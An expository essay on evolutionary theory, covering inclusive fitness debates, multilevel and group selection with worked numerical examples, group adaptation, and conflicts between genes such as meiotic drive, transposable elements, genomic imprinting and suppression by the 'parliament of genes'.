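In 2019, Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions objected to the standard definition of inclusive fitness, which excludes everything due to an individual's social environment. A queen of the higher termites can't reproduce without workers, so this definition gives her an inclusive fitness of zero. Selection should then never favour becoming a queen, which is absurd. Fromhage and Jennions proposed using "folk inclusive fitness" instead, which counts all of an individual's actual offspring plus its relatedness-weighted effects on others.

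Wild and West reply that stripping removes only what is unusual about an individual's social environment, not what everyone in the population experiences. They compare the roles of queen and worker to see which gives higher inclusive fitness. If a queen with f offspring swapped places with a worker, she would lose f and gain rf by helping the worker to reproduce. That is a net loss whenever r is below 1, so inclusive fitness theory predicts that being the queen is much better.

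They also argue that folk inclusive fitness repeats the mistake in *Sociobiology*. Fromhage and Jennions had anticipated this problem and proposed comparing an individual's folk inclusive fitness with what it would have been if that individual alone had not acted. In the earlier example with b = 1.5 and c = 1, the help a carrier receives appears on both sides and cancels. The result is −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, which is the inclusive fitness effect. Wild and West conclude that the folk version introduces an error that the correction then removes.

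They seem to be right about the direction of selection. Fromhage and Jennions have a better case about what Hamilton meant than Wild and West allow, because his definition refers to the fitness an individual would have without "any of the harms or benefits" of its social environment. But decades of practice support Wild and West. Models of the sex ratio, for example, would make no sense if they left out competition from other parents' sons.

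In their defence, the organism fully controls its inclusive fitness only if the population's average behaviour is treated as fixed background. But selection changes that average as the trait spreads, so the background changes too. Fisher's theorem had the same difficulty with the "environment".

### What weak selection buys

The usual defence of additivity is that selection mostly works on tiny differences. Suppose siblings in the nest example help with probability z, and a mutant helps with probability z + 0.01. The part of the bonus that depends on both siblings being mutants is 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.00008, while the extra help directly reduces the mutant's own fitness by 0.01. If we ignore the smaller term, the remaining effects are additive and each depends only on the actor. Whether the mutant has an advantage also no longer depends on how common it is, except when z is very close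 to the point where the advantage is zero. The same reasoning restores actor's control in the alarm-call example.

Critics say this defends one questionable assumption with another. Birch replies that Hamilton had independent reasons to assume weak selection because, like Fisher, he thought that complex adaptations arise through many small changes. Fisher compared a mutation to turning the focus knob of a microscope at random. A very small turn has a 50% chance of improving the focus, but a large one will probably overshoot. Motoo Kimura later objected that chance often eliminates mutations with small effects. H. Allen Orr showed that early steps towards an optimum tend to be large and later ones small. So weak selection is most plausible when a population is close to an optimum, and less plausible when a new kind of behaviour first appears.

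Wild and West use the same approximation for synergy. If we leave out competition between neighbours, their rule is that helping will be more common than not helping in the long run when

rb − c + ½(1 + r)d > 0

where d is the bonus. In the nest example, this comes to +0.1, which is the allele's advantage at a frequency of 50%. The rule therefore says something about the long run, but not whether a rare helper can invade, which it can't.

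S. R. Levin and Grafen (2019) call inclusive fitness "an indispensable approximation" for understanding how organisms are designed. Birch makes a similar case by imagining a social behaviour that evolves in stages. Selection first increases the benefits to the actor, then the benefits to its relatives, and finally reduces the cost of helping them. The actor's inclusive fitness rises at every stage, while its own number of offspring and that of its relatives do not, so inclusive fitness can serve as a standard of improvement throughout. Birch denies that this shows organisms are optimal.

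Even when every evolutionary step improves inclusive fitness, populations can evolve towards different outcomes. For small mutations in the nest example, the inclusive fitness effect of helping more is −0.5 + 1.2z, which is negative when z is below about 0.42 and positive when it is above. A population that starts at z = 0.3 therefore evolves towards never helping, where everyone scores 0. One that starts at z = 0.5 evolves towards always helping, where everyone scores 0.8.

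## Can groups have an objective of their own?

Inclusive fitness is a property of individuals, but selection can also act on whole groups. A group of animals that help one another may leave more descendants than a group that doesn't, even though each helper leaves fewer than the non-helpers in its own group. Biologists call selection within and between groups multilevel selection, and some also apply the idea to competition between human groups with different customs. If groups evolve as though designed for a purpose, selection may have at least two objectives.

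In the first half of the twentieth century, many biologists assumed that animals evolve to act for the good of their group. G. C. Williams did much to discredit this assumption in 1966. He distinguished a "herd of fleet deer" from a "fleet herd of deer". A herd may escape wolves simply because each deer evolved to run fast to save itself. In that case, the speed benefits the herd but isn't an adaptation of the herd.

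### Altruists in two groups

Suppose two groups of ten contain 8 and 2 altruists. Each member has 1 offspring plus 5 times the share of altruists in its group, except that altruists have one fewer because helping others reduces their own reproduction. Offspring are the same type as their parents.

| | Altruists | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per non-altruist | Total offspring | Altruists among offspring |
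|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 8 of 10 | 4 | 5 | 42 | 32 (76%) |
| Second group | 2 of 10 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| Both groups | 10 of 20 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 60 | 34 (57%) |

The share of altruists falls within both groups, from 80% to 76% in one and from 20% to 11% in the other. But it rises from 50% to 57% overall, because the group with more altruists produces 42 of the 60 offspring.

In 1972 Price published a version of his equation for the change in a trait's average that separates these two effects:

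w̄Δp̄ = Cov(W, P) + E[Cov(w, p)]

Here p is 1 for an altruist and 0 for anyone else, and w is an individual's number of offspring. P and W are the averages of p and w within a group. Cov(W, P), the between-group term, is positive if groups with a larger share of altruists tend to have more offspring per member. E[Cov(w, p)], the within-group term, is the covariance of w and p inside each group, averaged across groups.

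In the example, the groups average 4.2 and 1.8 offspring, 1.2 above and 1.2 below the overall mean of 3. Their shares of altruists are 0.3 above and 0.3 below one half, so the between-group term is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Within each group, altruists have one offspring fewer than non-altruists, so the within-group covariance is −1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16. The two terms add to 0.20, and dividing by the mean fitness of 3 gives the increase of 0.067 in the share of altruists.

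If the groups stayed separate and kept growing under the same rule, altruism would eventually disappear. The overall share of altruists would peak at about 64% in the third generation and drop below half by the sixth. By then nearly everyone would belong to the first group, where the share of altruists falls every generation. Altruism can last only if new groups keep forming with different shares of altruists. In this model, the overall share of altruists rises when more than a fifth of the total variance in altruism lies between groups, and here 36% does. If groups of ten formed at random from a large population, only about 10% would, and the share of altruists would fall.

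### Selecting beetles and hens by the group

Experimenters have shown that selection between groups can have large effects. In the 1970s, Michael Wade kept flour beetles in many small colonies, each founded by 16 adults. Every 37 days he counted the adults, then founded new colonies from the largest colonies in one treatment and from the smallest in another. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds the colonies selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. It also mentions signs that selection for large colonies worked against selection within them. Flour beetles eat the eggs and pupae of their own species, so a cannibal can gain food while shrinking its colony.

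When hens share a cage, the best layer may be a bird that injures its cagemates, so breeding from the best individuals can make the flock worse. From 1982, the poultry geneticist William Muir instead housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each cage as a unit. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to about 9% in the third, close to that of unselected hens housed alone. Annual egg production rose from 91 to 237 per hen. Because these changes were so large for one generation, some of the improvement may reflect differences between years.

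These experiments show that differences between groups can be heritable and can respond to selection. They are weak evidence about what natural selection favours, because the experimenter chose which groups would reproduce. Wade, for example, could make colonies evolve to be large or small. The experiments also don't show that group selection is a different process from kin selection, since Muir's cagemates were sisters or half-sisters.

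### One process described in two ways?

Hamilton's rule, that helping spreads if rb exceeds c, gives the same answer for the two groups. An altruist loses 1 offspring by helping but also raises its group's share of altruists by a tenth, which gives it back 0.5, so c is 0.5. Each of its nine groupmates also gains 0.5, so b is 4.5. On average, 64% of an altruist's groupmates are altruists, compared with 36% of a non-altruist's, so r is 0.29. The advantage of altruism is therefore 0.29 × 4.5 − 0.5 = 0.8, which matches the difference between 3.4 and 2.6 offspring. Multiplying this advantage by the variance of p, 0.25, gives 0.20 again.

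A third method, contextual analysis, estimates how an individual's fitness depends on its own type and on its group's share of altruists, holding the other factor fixed in each case. In the example, these effects are −1 and +5.

| Method | Part that favours altruism | Part that opposes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation | Between groups: +0.36 | Within groups: −0.16 | +0.20 |
| Hamilton's rule | Effect on groupmates: +0.325 | Effect on the altruist: −0.125 | +0.20 |
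| Contextual analysis | Group's share of altruists: +0.45 | Own altruism: −0.25 | +0.20 |

Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, report that most biologists consider kin and multilevel selection formally equivalent. If so, group fitness isn't a second objective alongside inclusive fitness. A biologist who added the benefits of group selection to those of kin selection would count the same offspring twice.

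Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, show that the equivalence holds for the regression version of Hamilton's rule, whereas critics who deny it often use a version that requires effects to add up. The multilevel split requires groups that don't overlap, so the kin selection approach is more general in this respect. Kramer and Meunier describe another objection, that groups split, merge and die out at different times, while the usual equations track change only over short periods.

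Okasha and others argue that two descriptions can give the same total without being equally good accounts of the causes. Birch and Okasha consider animals that meet in pairs, interact once and separate. Calling each pair a group seems to add confusion rather than insight. By contrast, if an allele harms its carriers but gets into more than half of their offspring, it is natural to say that selection favours it at one level and opposes it at another.

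It is hard to decide how much selection at each level contributes to a change. Suppose that sharp eyesight gives its owner one extra offspring and affects nobody else, and that 8 members of one group of 10 and 2 members of another have it. By the Price method, 36% of the change counts as group selection, although belonging to a group makes no difference to anyone. Contextual analysis correctly finds none, but it has a problem when every group sends out the same number of young. An individual's success can still depend on its groupmates, so the method finds group selection even though no group outdoes another. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, points out that the two methods define group selection differently.

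*Group selection and contextual analysis* (Earnshaw 2015) argues that the problem cases for contextual analysis can be resolved, but that some of them have no determinate split between group and individual selection. This happens when the effects of an individual's type and its group's character interact. Suppose only altruists benefit from one another's help, so neither being an altruist nor living among altruists is useful without the other. The benefit can't be divided between the two, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

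If Okasha is right that group and individual selection can be causally distinct, they can push the same trait in opposite directions. This doesn't imply that selection has two objectives, because the population may settle at a compromise that isn't best for either groups or the individuals competing within them.

The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat argues that distinct levels of selection are artefacts of measuring fitness over different periods. Suppose the offspring in the example form new groups of ten. The first group then founds 4.2 new groups on average and the second founds 1.8, the same as their members' average numbers of offspring. Individuals and groups seem to have different interests only if we measure an individual's success over the short time it competes with its groupmates and a group's success over the longer time it takes to found new groups. If we measure both over the same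 period, in his view, there is one process and groups have no separate objective.

This seems convincing when a group's success is the sum of its members' success, but it is less clear when groups reproduce as units. Kramer and Meunier distinguish models in which group fitness is the average fitness of the members from models in which it is the number of offspring groups, and argue that the two kinds describe different natural processes.

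### When does a group maximize its own fitness?

Selection between groups doesn't by itself make groups well designed. In the example, a group of ten altruists would be the most productive possible, with 5 offspring per member. But a non-altruist in that group would have 5.5, so non-altruism would spread. A population in which every group is optimal is therefore not stable.

In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen extend Grafen's Formal Darwinism from organisms to groups. They treat each group as an agent that maximizes its expected reproductive success, then check whether six links between optimization and changes in gene frequency still hold.

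All six links hold if the members of each group are clones, because genetic differences then exist only between groups and there is no selection within groups. Four links hold if members differ genetically but something suppresses competition, so that all members have the same expected success. The other two can fail because a better group may need several new variants together. For example, a colony might benefit from having both a new type of guard and a new type of forager, but not from having only one of them. When members differ genetically and can compete, none of the six links holds in general.

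Gardner and Grafen think a group can have an objective, but only if there is practically no selection within it. In their view, honeybee colonies come close, because workers stop one another from reproducing, a behaviour known as policing. But they deny that policing is itself a group adaptation. A colony can have adaptations of its own only once conflict inside it has been suppressed, so policing, which suppresses that conflict, must be explained by the inclusive fitness of the workers.

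Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, find that the result depends on which genes count. If only genes present in the population count, clonal groups satisfy every link, but groups with suppressed competition can fail one. Okasha and Paternotte imagine groups of four containing types A and B, with mixed groups (AABB) doing better than uniform ones (AAAA and BBBB). If the two uniform kinds are equally common, A and B have the same average success, so neither spreads even though some groups do better than others. The sickle-cell equilibrium has the same structure.

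Grafen's original definition avoids this failure by also counting hypothetical genes, which reverses the ranking. Groups with suppressed competition now pass, because no gene, real or hypothetical, could benefit from being in one member rather than another. (Okasha and Paternotte think the missing variants are no more of a problem here than for organisms that need several mutations at once.) Clonal groups can fail, because some members may receive more help than others and leave more offspring, so a hypothetical gene found only in those members would spread. With this definition, all the links hold exactly when the members of each group are equally fit.

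Okasha and Paternotte add a test to capture Williams's point about deer. Clonal aphids that ignore one another may all be equally fit, and so satisfy the links, without forming a functioning unit. The test is whether a group's members would still be equally fit if some of them had different genes. The aphids' fitness would diverge, whereas in a group that suppresses competition it would stay equal.

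Some supporters of multilevel selection use a looser definition, under which a group trait is a group adaptation if between-group selection mainly shaped it, even if some conflict remains. Kramer and Meunier discuss a related dispute over Jonathan Pruitt and Charles Goodnight's study of social spiders. Colonies whose mix of docile and aggressive spiders matched the natural local mix survived, while others perished, and Pruitt and Goodnight called the mix a group adaptation. Critics replied that the study hadn't ruled out conflict within colonies or selection on individuals. Journals have since retracted a number of Pruitt's papers over data irregularities, so the case is more useful for understanding the definitions than as evidence about spiders.

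*A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the strict account to insect colonies in which one queen reproduces and the workers never do. In this model, selection acts entirely between colonies. If the queen's genes determine the colony's characteristics, all six links hold. If workers' genes also matter, one of the links is guaranteed to be informative only when workers are related to the queen.

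The model doesn't divide individuals by sex, so it leaves out a well-known conflict between queens and workers. In ants, bees and wasps, a worker is more closely related to her full sisters than to her brothers, while a queen is equally related to her daughters and her sons. Even sterile workers can therefore gain by raising more females than would be best for the queen. Gardner and Grafen cite this conflict as a reason a sterile caste isn't enough to make a colony a superorganism.

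Where the strict conditions hold, group fitness and inclusive fitness are compatible objectives. In a clonal group, each member maximizes its inclusive fitness by doing what is best for the group. Where competition within the group is suppressed, members may have different interests but can advance them only through the group's success. Multicellular organisms largely meet both conditions. Most animals develop from a single cell, so their cells are nearly clones, and the fair division of chromosomes into eggs and sperm stops most genes from gaining at the expense of others in the same body.

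## What happens when genes in one body conflict?

Some genes get around the fair division of chromosomes by reaching more than half of their carrier's offspring or by copying themselves into new places in the genome. Biologists call these selfish genetic elements. Ågren and Clark (2018, *Selfish genetic elements*) define them as elements that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or suffers. These elements are a problem for Grafen's argument that selection gives every part of an organism the same goal, because he assumed that all the genes involved are inherited in the same way.

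### Three ways for genes to disagree

Andy Gardner and Francisco Úbeda extend the idea of an inclusive-fitness maximizer to the single gene, meaning one physical piece of DNA in one body. They imagine giving the gene full control of a trait and ask which version of the trait would most benefit its copies in its carrier and the carrier's relatives. Two genes conflict, or "disagree", if a change in the trait would help the copies of one and harm the copies of the other.

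In their theory, genes can conflict because they differ in where they came from, where they are going or where they are now. The X chromosome provides an example of each. In mammals and fruit flies, females have two X chromosomes, while males have an X from their mother and a Y from their father. A male passes his X to all of his daughters and none of his sons. The other chromosomes, called autosomes, come equally from both parents and go equally to both sexes.

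Suppose that a male can help his mother's other offspring, who all have different fathers. His X chromosome came from his mother, so a gene on it has a ½ chance of being in each sibling. An autosomal gene has only a ¼ chance, because it may have come from his father. If he can care for his daughters, each of them carries his X-linked genes and has a ½ chance of carrying any given autosomal gene.

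The third case is an ornament that attracts predators to any animal that has it but brings extra matings only to males. Because females have two X chromosomes and males have one, a copy of an X-linked gene is in a male a third of the time, while a copy of an autosomal gene is in a male half the time. The table gives the net effect for each gene when predation lowers the carrier's fitness by 1.

| Disagreement about | Trait | Benefit | Autosomal gene | X-linked gene |
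|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the genes came from | Helping the mother's other offspring | 3 | 3 × ¼ − 1 = −0.25 | 3 × ½ − 1 = +0.50 |
| Where they are going | Caring for daughters | 1.5 | 1.5 × ½ − 1 = −0.25 | 1.5 × 1 − 1 = +0.50 |
| Where they now are | Ornament | 2.5 | 2.5 × ½ − 1 = +0.25 | 2.5 × ⅓ − 1 = −0.17 |

There is no conflict if the cost is very low or very high, because then both genes do better with the same choice.

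This definition avoids two mistakes. The first is treating genes as in conflict whenever they have opposite effects. If a population's bodies are too small, a mutation that makes them slightly too large can spread, and mutations elsewhere that shrink them a little will follow. These genes have opposite effects, but they all do best at the same body size, so they aren't in conflict. The second mistake is defining conflict as selection within the body against selection between bodies, which leaves out conflicts between genes that follow the normal rules of inheritance but have different interests. Gardner and Úbeda's theory identifies only where conflicts can arise. It doesn't predict which gene will prevail.

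### Meiotic drive

Meiotic drive is the transmission of an allele to more than half of a carrier's offspring. Suppose that a rare allele reaches 90% of its carriers' offspring but makes them 30% less fertile. In a population of constant size, an ordinary individual has two offspring, so each copy of an ordinary allele leaves one copy on average. Each copy of the driving allele leaves

0.9 × 2 × 0.7 = 1.26

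so it becomes 26% more common per generation even though it harms everyone who carries it. The Price equation separates the two effects. As a proportion of the allele's frequency, the selection term is −0.30, because carriers have fewer offspring, and the transmission term is +0.56, because the offspring they do have carry the allele unusually often.

If mating is random and one copy is enough to cause the full loss of fertility, nothing stops the allele before it reaches everyone:

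| Generation | Frequency of the driving allele | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.94 |
| 15 | 37% | 0.82 |
| 17 | 61% | 0.75 |
| 22 | Nearly 100% | 0.70 |

By the end, no rival alleles remain, so drive no longer brings any advantage, but the population is still 30% less fertile.

The best-known driver in mammals is the t-haplotype, a variant of part of chromosome 17 in mice. Trivers reports in *Genetic conflict within the individual* that a male with one copy passes it to 90% of his offspring when a female mates only with him. The t-haplotype produces a poison that damages developing sperm and an antidote that protects the sperm carrying the t-haplotype. Some damaged sperm swim in spirals, and others prematurely release the chemicals they need to enter an egg.

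Drive occurs only in males in this case, which makes it harder for a costly allele to spread. If the 30% cost applied to both sexes, a copy would leave 1.26 copies in a male and 0.7 in a female, an average of 0.98, and the allele would slowly disappear. The t-haplotype mainly harms mice with two copies, which either die or, if male, are sterile. These mice are scarce while the haplotype is rare, so it can spread at first and then level off, as the sickle-cell allele does.

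Fruit flies have a similar system called *Segregation Distorter*. According to *The roles of gene duplications in the dynamics of evolutionary conflicts*, its main parts are a partial duplicate of a gene for moving proteins in and out of the cell nucleus and a short version of a stretch of repetitive DNA called *Responder*. Sperm that carry the ordinary chromosome have a long version of *Responder*, and they fail to pack their DNA tightly and never mature. The two parts have to stay together, because a duplicate on a chromosome with the long version would disable the sperm carrying that chromosome. Inversions, stretches of chromosome that have flipped around, keep the two parts together by preventing recombination.

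The t-haplotype has acquired four inversions over about three million years and now makes up around 1% of the mouse genome. Trivers notes that this whole region has nearly stopped recombining with the normal chromosome. As a result, natural selection is less able to separate good mutations from bad ones there, so a selfish element can do more harm than it did originally.

### Genes that copy themselves

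Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Suppose an element sits on one chromosome and adds a copy to a different one before the animal makes eggs or sperm. Each egg or sperm then has a ½ chance of getting each copy, so it gets one copy on average instead of half a copy. An element that always did this could spread even if it nearly halved its carrier's number of offspring. Real elements copy themselves much less often, so they can spread only if they do much less harm.

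Trivers estimates that at least half of the human genome consists of transposable elements or their remains. In 1980, Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick, and separately Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, argued in *Nature* that much DNA persists without benefiting the organism. Before then, biologists had usually looked for a function for such DNA.

In one well-documented invasion, the P element entered the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from another fly species in the twentieth century. Within a few decades it had spread to wild populations around the world, while laboratory strains collected earlier lacked it. When males with the element mate with females from those strains, many of their offspring are sterile. Flies that inherit the element from their mother also receive small RNA molecules that silence it.

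Homing endonuclease genes, found in yeast and other simple organisms, copy themselves more precisely. Each codes for a protein that cuts the partner chromosome at the matching site. The cell repairs the break using the chromosome that carries the gene as a template, which copies the gene into the gap. Trivers reports that in laboratory populations these genes spread when organisms mate with non-relatives but not when they inbreed. With inbreeding, few partner chromosomes lack the gene, and the harm it does stays within the lineages that carry it.

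### Sons, daughters and pollen

The sex ratio is the clearest example of conflict between genes in one body. Fisher's argument for equal investment in sons and daughters applies to autosomal genes, which both sexes inherit equally. Genes on the Y chromosome pass only from father to son, so in a family of ten, a father's Y reaches all ten children if they are all sons but only five if the sexes are equal. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have a small genome of their own, which in most animals comes only from the mother. All ten children inherit her mitochondria, but only daughters pass them on, so ten daughters give mitochondrial genes twice as many routes into later generations as five sons and five daughters.

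These differences can be disastrous for a population. Hamilton showed in 1967 that a "driving" Y chromosome, one that disables sperm carrying an X, could drive a species extinct. If 1% of males have a driving Y and father as many offspring as other males, but only sons, the ratio of driving to ordinary Y chromosomes doubles each generation. After ten generations, about 91% of males have the driving Y, and only about 4% of the next generation is female. The driving Y keeps becoming more common relative to the ordinary Y until almost no females are left.

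Trivers knows of no good example of an X or Y gene that biases how a father behaves towards his offspring, although drivers that disable sperm are well known. He suggests that the far more numerous autosomal genes may prevent such bias.

In plants, mitochondrial genes often win conflicts with nuclear genes, at least for a while. Most flowering plants produce both seeds and pollen, and in most species the mitochondria travel only in the seeds. Many species have mitochondrial genes that stop a plant from making pollen, a condition called cytoplasmic male sterility. Suppose an ordinary plant makes 10 seeds and fathers 10 more with its pollen, while a pollenless plant saves some resources and makes 11 seeds. The mitochondrial gene reaches 11 offspring instead of 10, so it spreads. A nuclear gene with the same effect would decline, because its carrier would have 11 offspring instead of 20. It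 could spread only if the plant more than doubled its seed production.

As pollenless plants spread, each remaining pollen producer fathers more seeds, with an average of 21 when half of the plants are pollenless. Selection then strongly favours nuclear "restorer" genes that turn pollen production back on, since a restored plant loses one seed and gains about 21 through pollen. Plant breeders use both pollen-blocking genes and restorers. They grow hybrid seed from pollenless mothers, which can't fertilize themselves, and include a restorer so that the farmer's crop produces pollen. In wild thyme, restorers have not fully counteracted the pollen-blocking genes, and in many populations more than half of the plants are female.

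### Genomic imprinting

In genomic imprinting, a gene's expression depends on whether it came from the mother or the father. In mammals this affects perhaps one or two hundred of about 20,000 genes. Chemical marks, added to the DNA in the parent's eggs or sperm, silence one copy in the offspring. This is surprising because it leaves the animal without a spare if the other copy fails.

David Haig's kinship theory, which he developed with Mark Westoby and Tom Moore from 1989, explains imprinting as a conflict over how much an offspring takes from its mother. Suppose that extra milk raises a pup's chance of survival by 0.10 but reduces its mother's expected number of later offspring by 0.30. A gene the pup inherited from its mother has a ½ chance of being in each of those later offspring. A gene it inherited from its father can be in them only if he is their father too. If a gene's effect doesn't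 depend on which parent it came from, selection averages over the two cases.

| Source of the pup's gene | All later offspring have other fathers | Half have the same father | All have the same father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| Father | +0.100 | +0.025 | −0.050 |
| Effect the same from either parent | +0.025 | −0.013 | −0.050 |

Unless mothers always keep the same mate, genes from fathers therefore gain from greater demands than genes from mothers do.

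When a gene's maternal and paternal copies have different optimal total outputs, selection can silence one copy completely. Suppose the best total output of a growth-factor gene is 100 units for copies from fathers and 80 for copies from mothers, and each copy initially makes 45. An allele that makes more when it comes from a father spreads because the total, 90, is below 100. An allele that makes less when it comes from a mother spreads because the total is above 80. These changes continue until the mother's copy makes nothing and the father's makes 100. By the same reasoning, the father's copy of a gene that restrains growth should fall silent.

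Two mouse genes fit this pattern well. *Igf2* codes for a growth factor, and in most fetal tissues only the father's copy is active. *Igf2r* codes for a receptor that captures the growth factor and sends it to be broken down, and only the mother's copy is active. In 1991, Thomas DeChiara, Elizabeth Robertson and Argiris Efstratiadis reported that pups that inherited a disabled *Igf2* from their father weighed about 60% as much as normal pups, while those that inherited it from their mother were normal in size. Pups that inherit a disabled *Igf2r* from their mother are 25–30% larger than normal and usually die around birth, but they survive if they also lack *Igf2*.

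These figures are good evidence that the two genes oppose each other, but they don't measure how far conflict distorts a normal mouse. A normal mouse's size results from both genes acting together and may be close to what is best for it. The conflict could still harm the mouse if each gene has evolved a stronger effect to counteract the other. The pup would then use resources on both effects, and losing either gene would do more damage.

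In people, some genes on chromosome 15 have no working spare copy, so losing the working one can cause disease. For several of these genes, only the father's copy works, and a child who lacks the father's copies has Prader–Willi syndrome. Affected babies have weak muscles and suck poorly, but from early childhood they develop an appetite that is very hard to satisfy. In much of the brain, only the mother's copy of a neighbouring gene, *UBE3A*, works. A child without it has Angelman syndrome, with severe learning disability, seizures, little or no speech, and frequent smiling and laughter. Each syndrome occurs in roughly one in 15,000 births.

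The kinship theory predicts poor sucking when genes from the father are missing, as in Prader-Willi syndrome, but the later overeating seems to contradict it. Haig and Robert Wharton suggested in 2003 that a child who eats other food after weaning takes less from its mother, so genes from the mother would favour appetite at that age. This is possible, but it shows how easily the theory can be made to fit either result. The evidence from Angelman syndrome is also ambiguous. Some researchers think the smiling attracts care, as the theory would predict when a gene from the mother is missing, but many of these babies feed badly too. Both syndromes are serious disorders of brain development, so their symptoms may reveal little about what the genes evolved to do.

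Other theories explain part of the pattern. Under the "ovarian time bomb" hypothesis, silencing growth genes in eggs stops an unfertilized egg from growing into a dangerous tumour. But silencing one essential gene would be enough for that, and the hypothesis doesn't explain imprinting in plants. Jason Wolf and Reinmar Hager proposed that offspring do better when their genes match their mother's, which favours using the copy that came from her. This could explain genes such as *Igf2r*, but not those active only when inherited from the father, such as *Igf2*. A third proposal is that imprinting began as a defence against transposable elements. Cells use similar chemical marks to silence transposable elements, and some imprinted genes derive from these elements, so the machinery of imprinting may have come from this defence. But this doesn't explain why selection kept the father's copy of one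 gene active and the mother's copy of another.

The strongest general evidence for the kinship theory is which organisms have imprinting. Researchers have found it in placental mammals, marsupials and the seeds of flowering plants, all of which have offspring that feed on the mother's resources after fertilization. They have not found it convincingly in birds or egg-laying mammals. Crosses between two species of deer mice also support the theory. When males of the promiscuous species mate with females of the monogamous one, the offspring and placentas grow too large, and the reverse cross produces small offspring. However, this is only one pair of species, and genes on the X chromosome contribute to the overgrowth. The theory seems well supported for growth before birth and much less so for behaviour.

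### The parliament of genes

Genes in one body have so many potential conflicts that it is puzzling how well organisms work. *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict* (Patten, Schenkel and Ågren, 2023) discusses this as the "paradox of the organism". Egbert Leigh proposed an answer in 1971. A driving allele harms most of the other genes in the body, so alleles elsewhere in the genome that suppress it can spread. Many more places in the genome can produce a suppressor than gain from the drive, so suppression should usually win. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament whose majority unites against any member that pursues its own advantage at the expense of the whole.

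Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested this argument with mathematical models and simulations. They considered genes that gain transmission by distorting a trait, such as the sex ratio, away from what is best for the individual. In their basic model, a suppressor spreads if it reduces the organism's fitness less than the distortion does. For example, if a universal distorter reduces fitness by 30% and a suppressor reduces it by 5%, carriers of the suppressor have 0.95/0.70 = 1.36 times the fitness of others. As the suppressor spreads, the distorter loses its advantage and disappears. A distorter that reduces fitness by only 3% escapes suppression, but it does little harm.

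Weak distorters also tend to become stronger. Mutants that distort the trait more reach more offspring, so they replace weaker versions until the distortion is harmful enough for a suppressor to spread. Scott and West found the same pattern in models of an X chromosome that biases the sex ratio, an imprinted gene for helping relatives, and a bacterial gene that spreads between cells and makes a product that neighbours share.

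New distorters keep arising, so a population may never be free of them. Scott and West estimate that the average distortion over evolutionary time is about

k × [θ / (1 − θ)] × (rate at which distorters arise / rate at which suppressors arise)

where k is the effect of an unsuppressed distorter, θ is the share of the genome that gains from it, and the rates are per locus. The Y chromosome has about 0.1% of the genes in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In women, the X chromosomes and mitochondria, which both gain from a bias towards daughters, have about 4%. If the two rates are equal, the average distortion is 0.1% of the full effect in the first case and 4.2% in the second.

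The conclusion depends on suppressors arising about as easily as distorters do. It also leaves out transposable elements and drivers like *Segregation Distorter* that gain by disabling rival sperm rather than by changing a trait. Scott and West exclude such drivers because the harm to the organism is also bad for the driver, so selection at every locus should reduce it. They are right about the direction of selection, but the t-haplotype still sterilizes males with two copies after about three million years.

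The majority's role in suppressing drivers may also be overstated. *Mendel's First Law* (Veller 2022) compares suppressors on the driver's own chromosome pair with suppressors on other chromosomes, in a model where the driver harms only individuals with two copies. A suppressor on another chromosome spreads because it restores fair transmission and so is found less often in offspring that have the harmful allele. A suppressor very close to the driver's locus, on the rival copy of the driver's chromosome, has a more direct advantage because it also avoids being displaced by the driver.

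A suppressor at any one locus on another chromosome is more likely to establish itself than one right beside the driver only if the driver reaches more than 75% of offspring, averaged over both sexes. But other chromosomes have many more loci, which can make up the difference. In a species without recombination, three chromosomes of equal size are enough for most suppressors to come from other chromosomes if the driver reaches 70% of offspring, but more than eleven are needed if it reaches only 52.5%. So Leigh's majority is most important against strong drivers, while neighbouring genes often suppress weak ones.

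### How often does suppression win?

Fruit flies provide the best evidence that suppressors evolve. Scott and West report that in most species with a known X-linked driver, researchers have found suppressors on both the autosomes and the Y chromosome. Wild populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger drive also tend to have stronger suppression. In laboratory populations of this species and one other, suppression evolved when an X-linked driver was present. In work on other kinds of sex-ratio distorter, a suppressor spread through the whole population in as few as five generations.

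Some drivers go unnoticed because suppressors keep them in check. The experiments in *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs* used gene editing to delete two suppressors from *D. simulans*, each of which makes small RNA molecules that silence matching genes. Males without *Tmy* were sterile, and males without *Nmy* had almost no sons. When both suppressors are present, the flies' sex ratio looks normal, but the flies now depend on genes whose main function is to suppress other genes. Crosses between species can also reveal hidden drivers by separating them from their suppressors.

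Suppression can itself be selfish. In fission yeast, the driver *wtf13* poisons spores that don't inherit it. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes an allele, *wtf18-2*, that makes an imitation of the driver's antidote. The imitation protects only the spores that inherit *wtf18-2*, so this allele also benefits from the poison. The *Nmy* suppressor is closer to what Leigh had in mind, because it protects both the sperm that carry it and those that don't.

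In people, most evidence suggests that both copies of a gene are equally likely to be passed on. Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues (2022), in *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*, examined DNA from 41,189 sperm from 25 men and found transmission close to 50:50, both at individual loci and across the genome. Earlier reports of distortion in families had often turned out to be genotyping errors. But a sample of 25 men would probably miss a rare driver, and counting sperm might not reveal one that, like the t-haplotype, makes sperm that lack it swim badly without killing them.

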